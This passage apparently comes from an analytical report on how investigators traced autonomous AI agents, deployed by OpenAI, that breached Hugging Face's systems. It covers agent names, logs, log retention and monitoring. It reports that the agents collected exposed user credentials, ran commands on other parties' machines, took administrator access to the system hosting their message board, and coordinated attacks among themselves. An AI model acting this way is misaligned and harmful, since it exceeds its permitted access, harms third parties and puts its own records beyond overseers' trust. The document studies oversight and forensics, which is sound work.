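The agents also needed a way to tell each other apart, so they made up names. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task chose a variation of that name to distinguish itself. Wijk and colleagues used such names to follow conversations, but at first mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. Identifiers issued by OpenAI would have been clearer, and investigators could have used them to link messages to transcripts without searching for matching text.

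Even with perfect identifiers, it would have been hard to assign responsibility, because different agents contributed different steps. One agent found the exposed user credentials and posted them to the board. It later found a way to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and another agent reproduced the method. A third, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hundreds of other agents also took part.

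The ancestor links proposed for instance identifiers wouldn't capture this, because these agents influenced each other through messages and hadn't created one another. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found 9 agents that had received assignments from a single coordinator, directly or through others. Tracing that influence requires a record of which agent read which message, as well as which agent wrote it.

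### Would required logs have helped?

OpenAI already had extensive logs of the attack, so a rule that only required it to keep them wouldn't have shortened the Hugging Face trace. The delay came from not connecting those logs with Hugging Face's disclosure.

Better logs would have helped afterwards. A timestamp on every action would have made it easier to compare OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. Storing the records where the agents couldn't reach them would have made them more trustworthy. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out.

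How long logs were kept may have mattered more in the slower cases. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access between 44 and 74 days after it happened. If OpenAI discovered it from its own logs, a deployer that deleted logs after 30 days would have missed it. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have covered every interval in the table if it had applied to these agents.

A person or program also has to read the logs. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff could then have stopped the agents before the breach, which would have been far more valuable than tracing them faster. But this is OpenAI's own assessment of an attack it already understood, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the system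 would have raised.

### Were ordinary forensics enough?

One objection is that none of this requires special identifiers for AI agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its techniques, and recommends familiar precautions such as short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts. The same argument can be made about tracing, since two companies compared credentials, a server name and a storage account, as investigators might after any break-in.

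The Hugging Face case supports much of this. Hugging Face cut off the agents before it knew whose they were, and the companies found the deployer without an agent identifier. Hugging Face says language models let it analyse the log in hours instead of days, although it had to use an open-weight model because commercial ones refused to process the attack commands.

Much of the trail led through other people's machines and accounts, and no published report shows that source IP addresses were enough to identify OpenAI. The server name did point to OpenAI, but the companies recognised its importance only after OpenAI called about the credentials.

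The trace also depended on OpenAI keeping its records, contacting Hugging Face and admitting what it had found. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saying that his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A criminal running the same agents would have had reason to delete the logs and stay silent, which would have left Hugging Face with only its own evidence.

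The table can't show how often that happens, because it includes only incidents in which an AI company or a government institute eventually acknowledged that the agents were its own. Cases where the affected service never noticed the agent, or noticed it but never found its deployer, would be missing.
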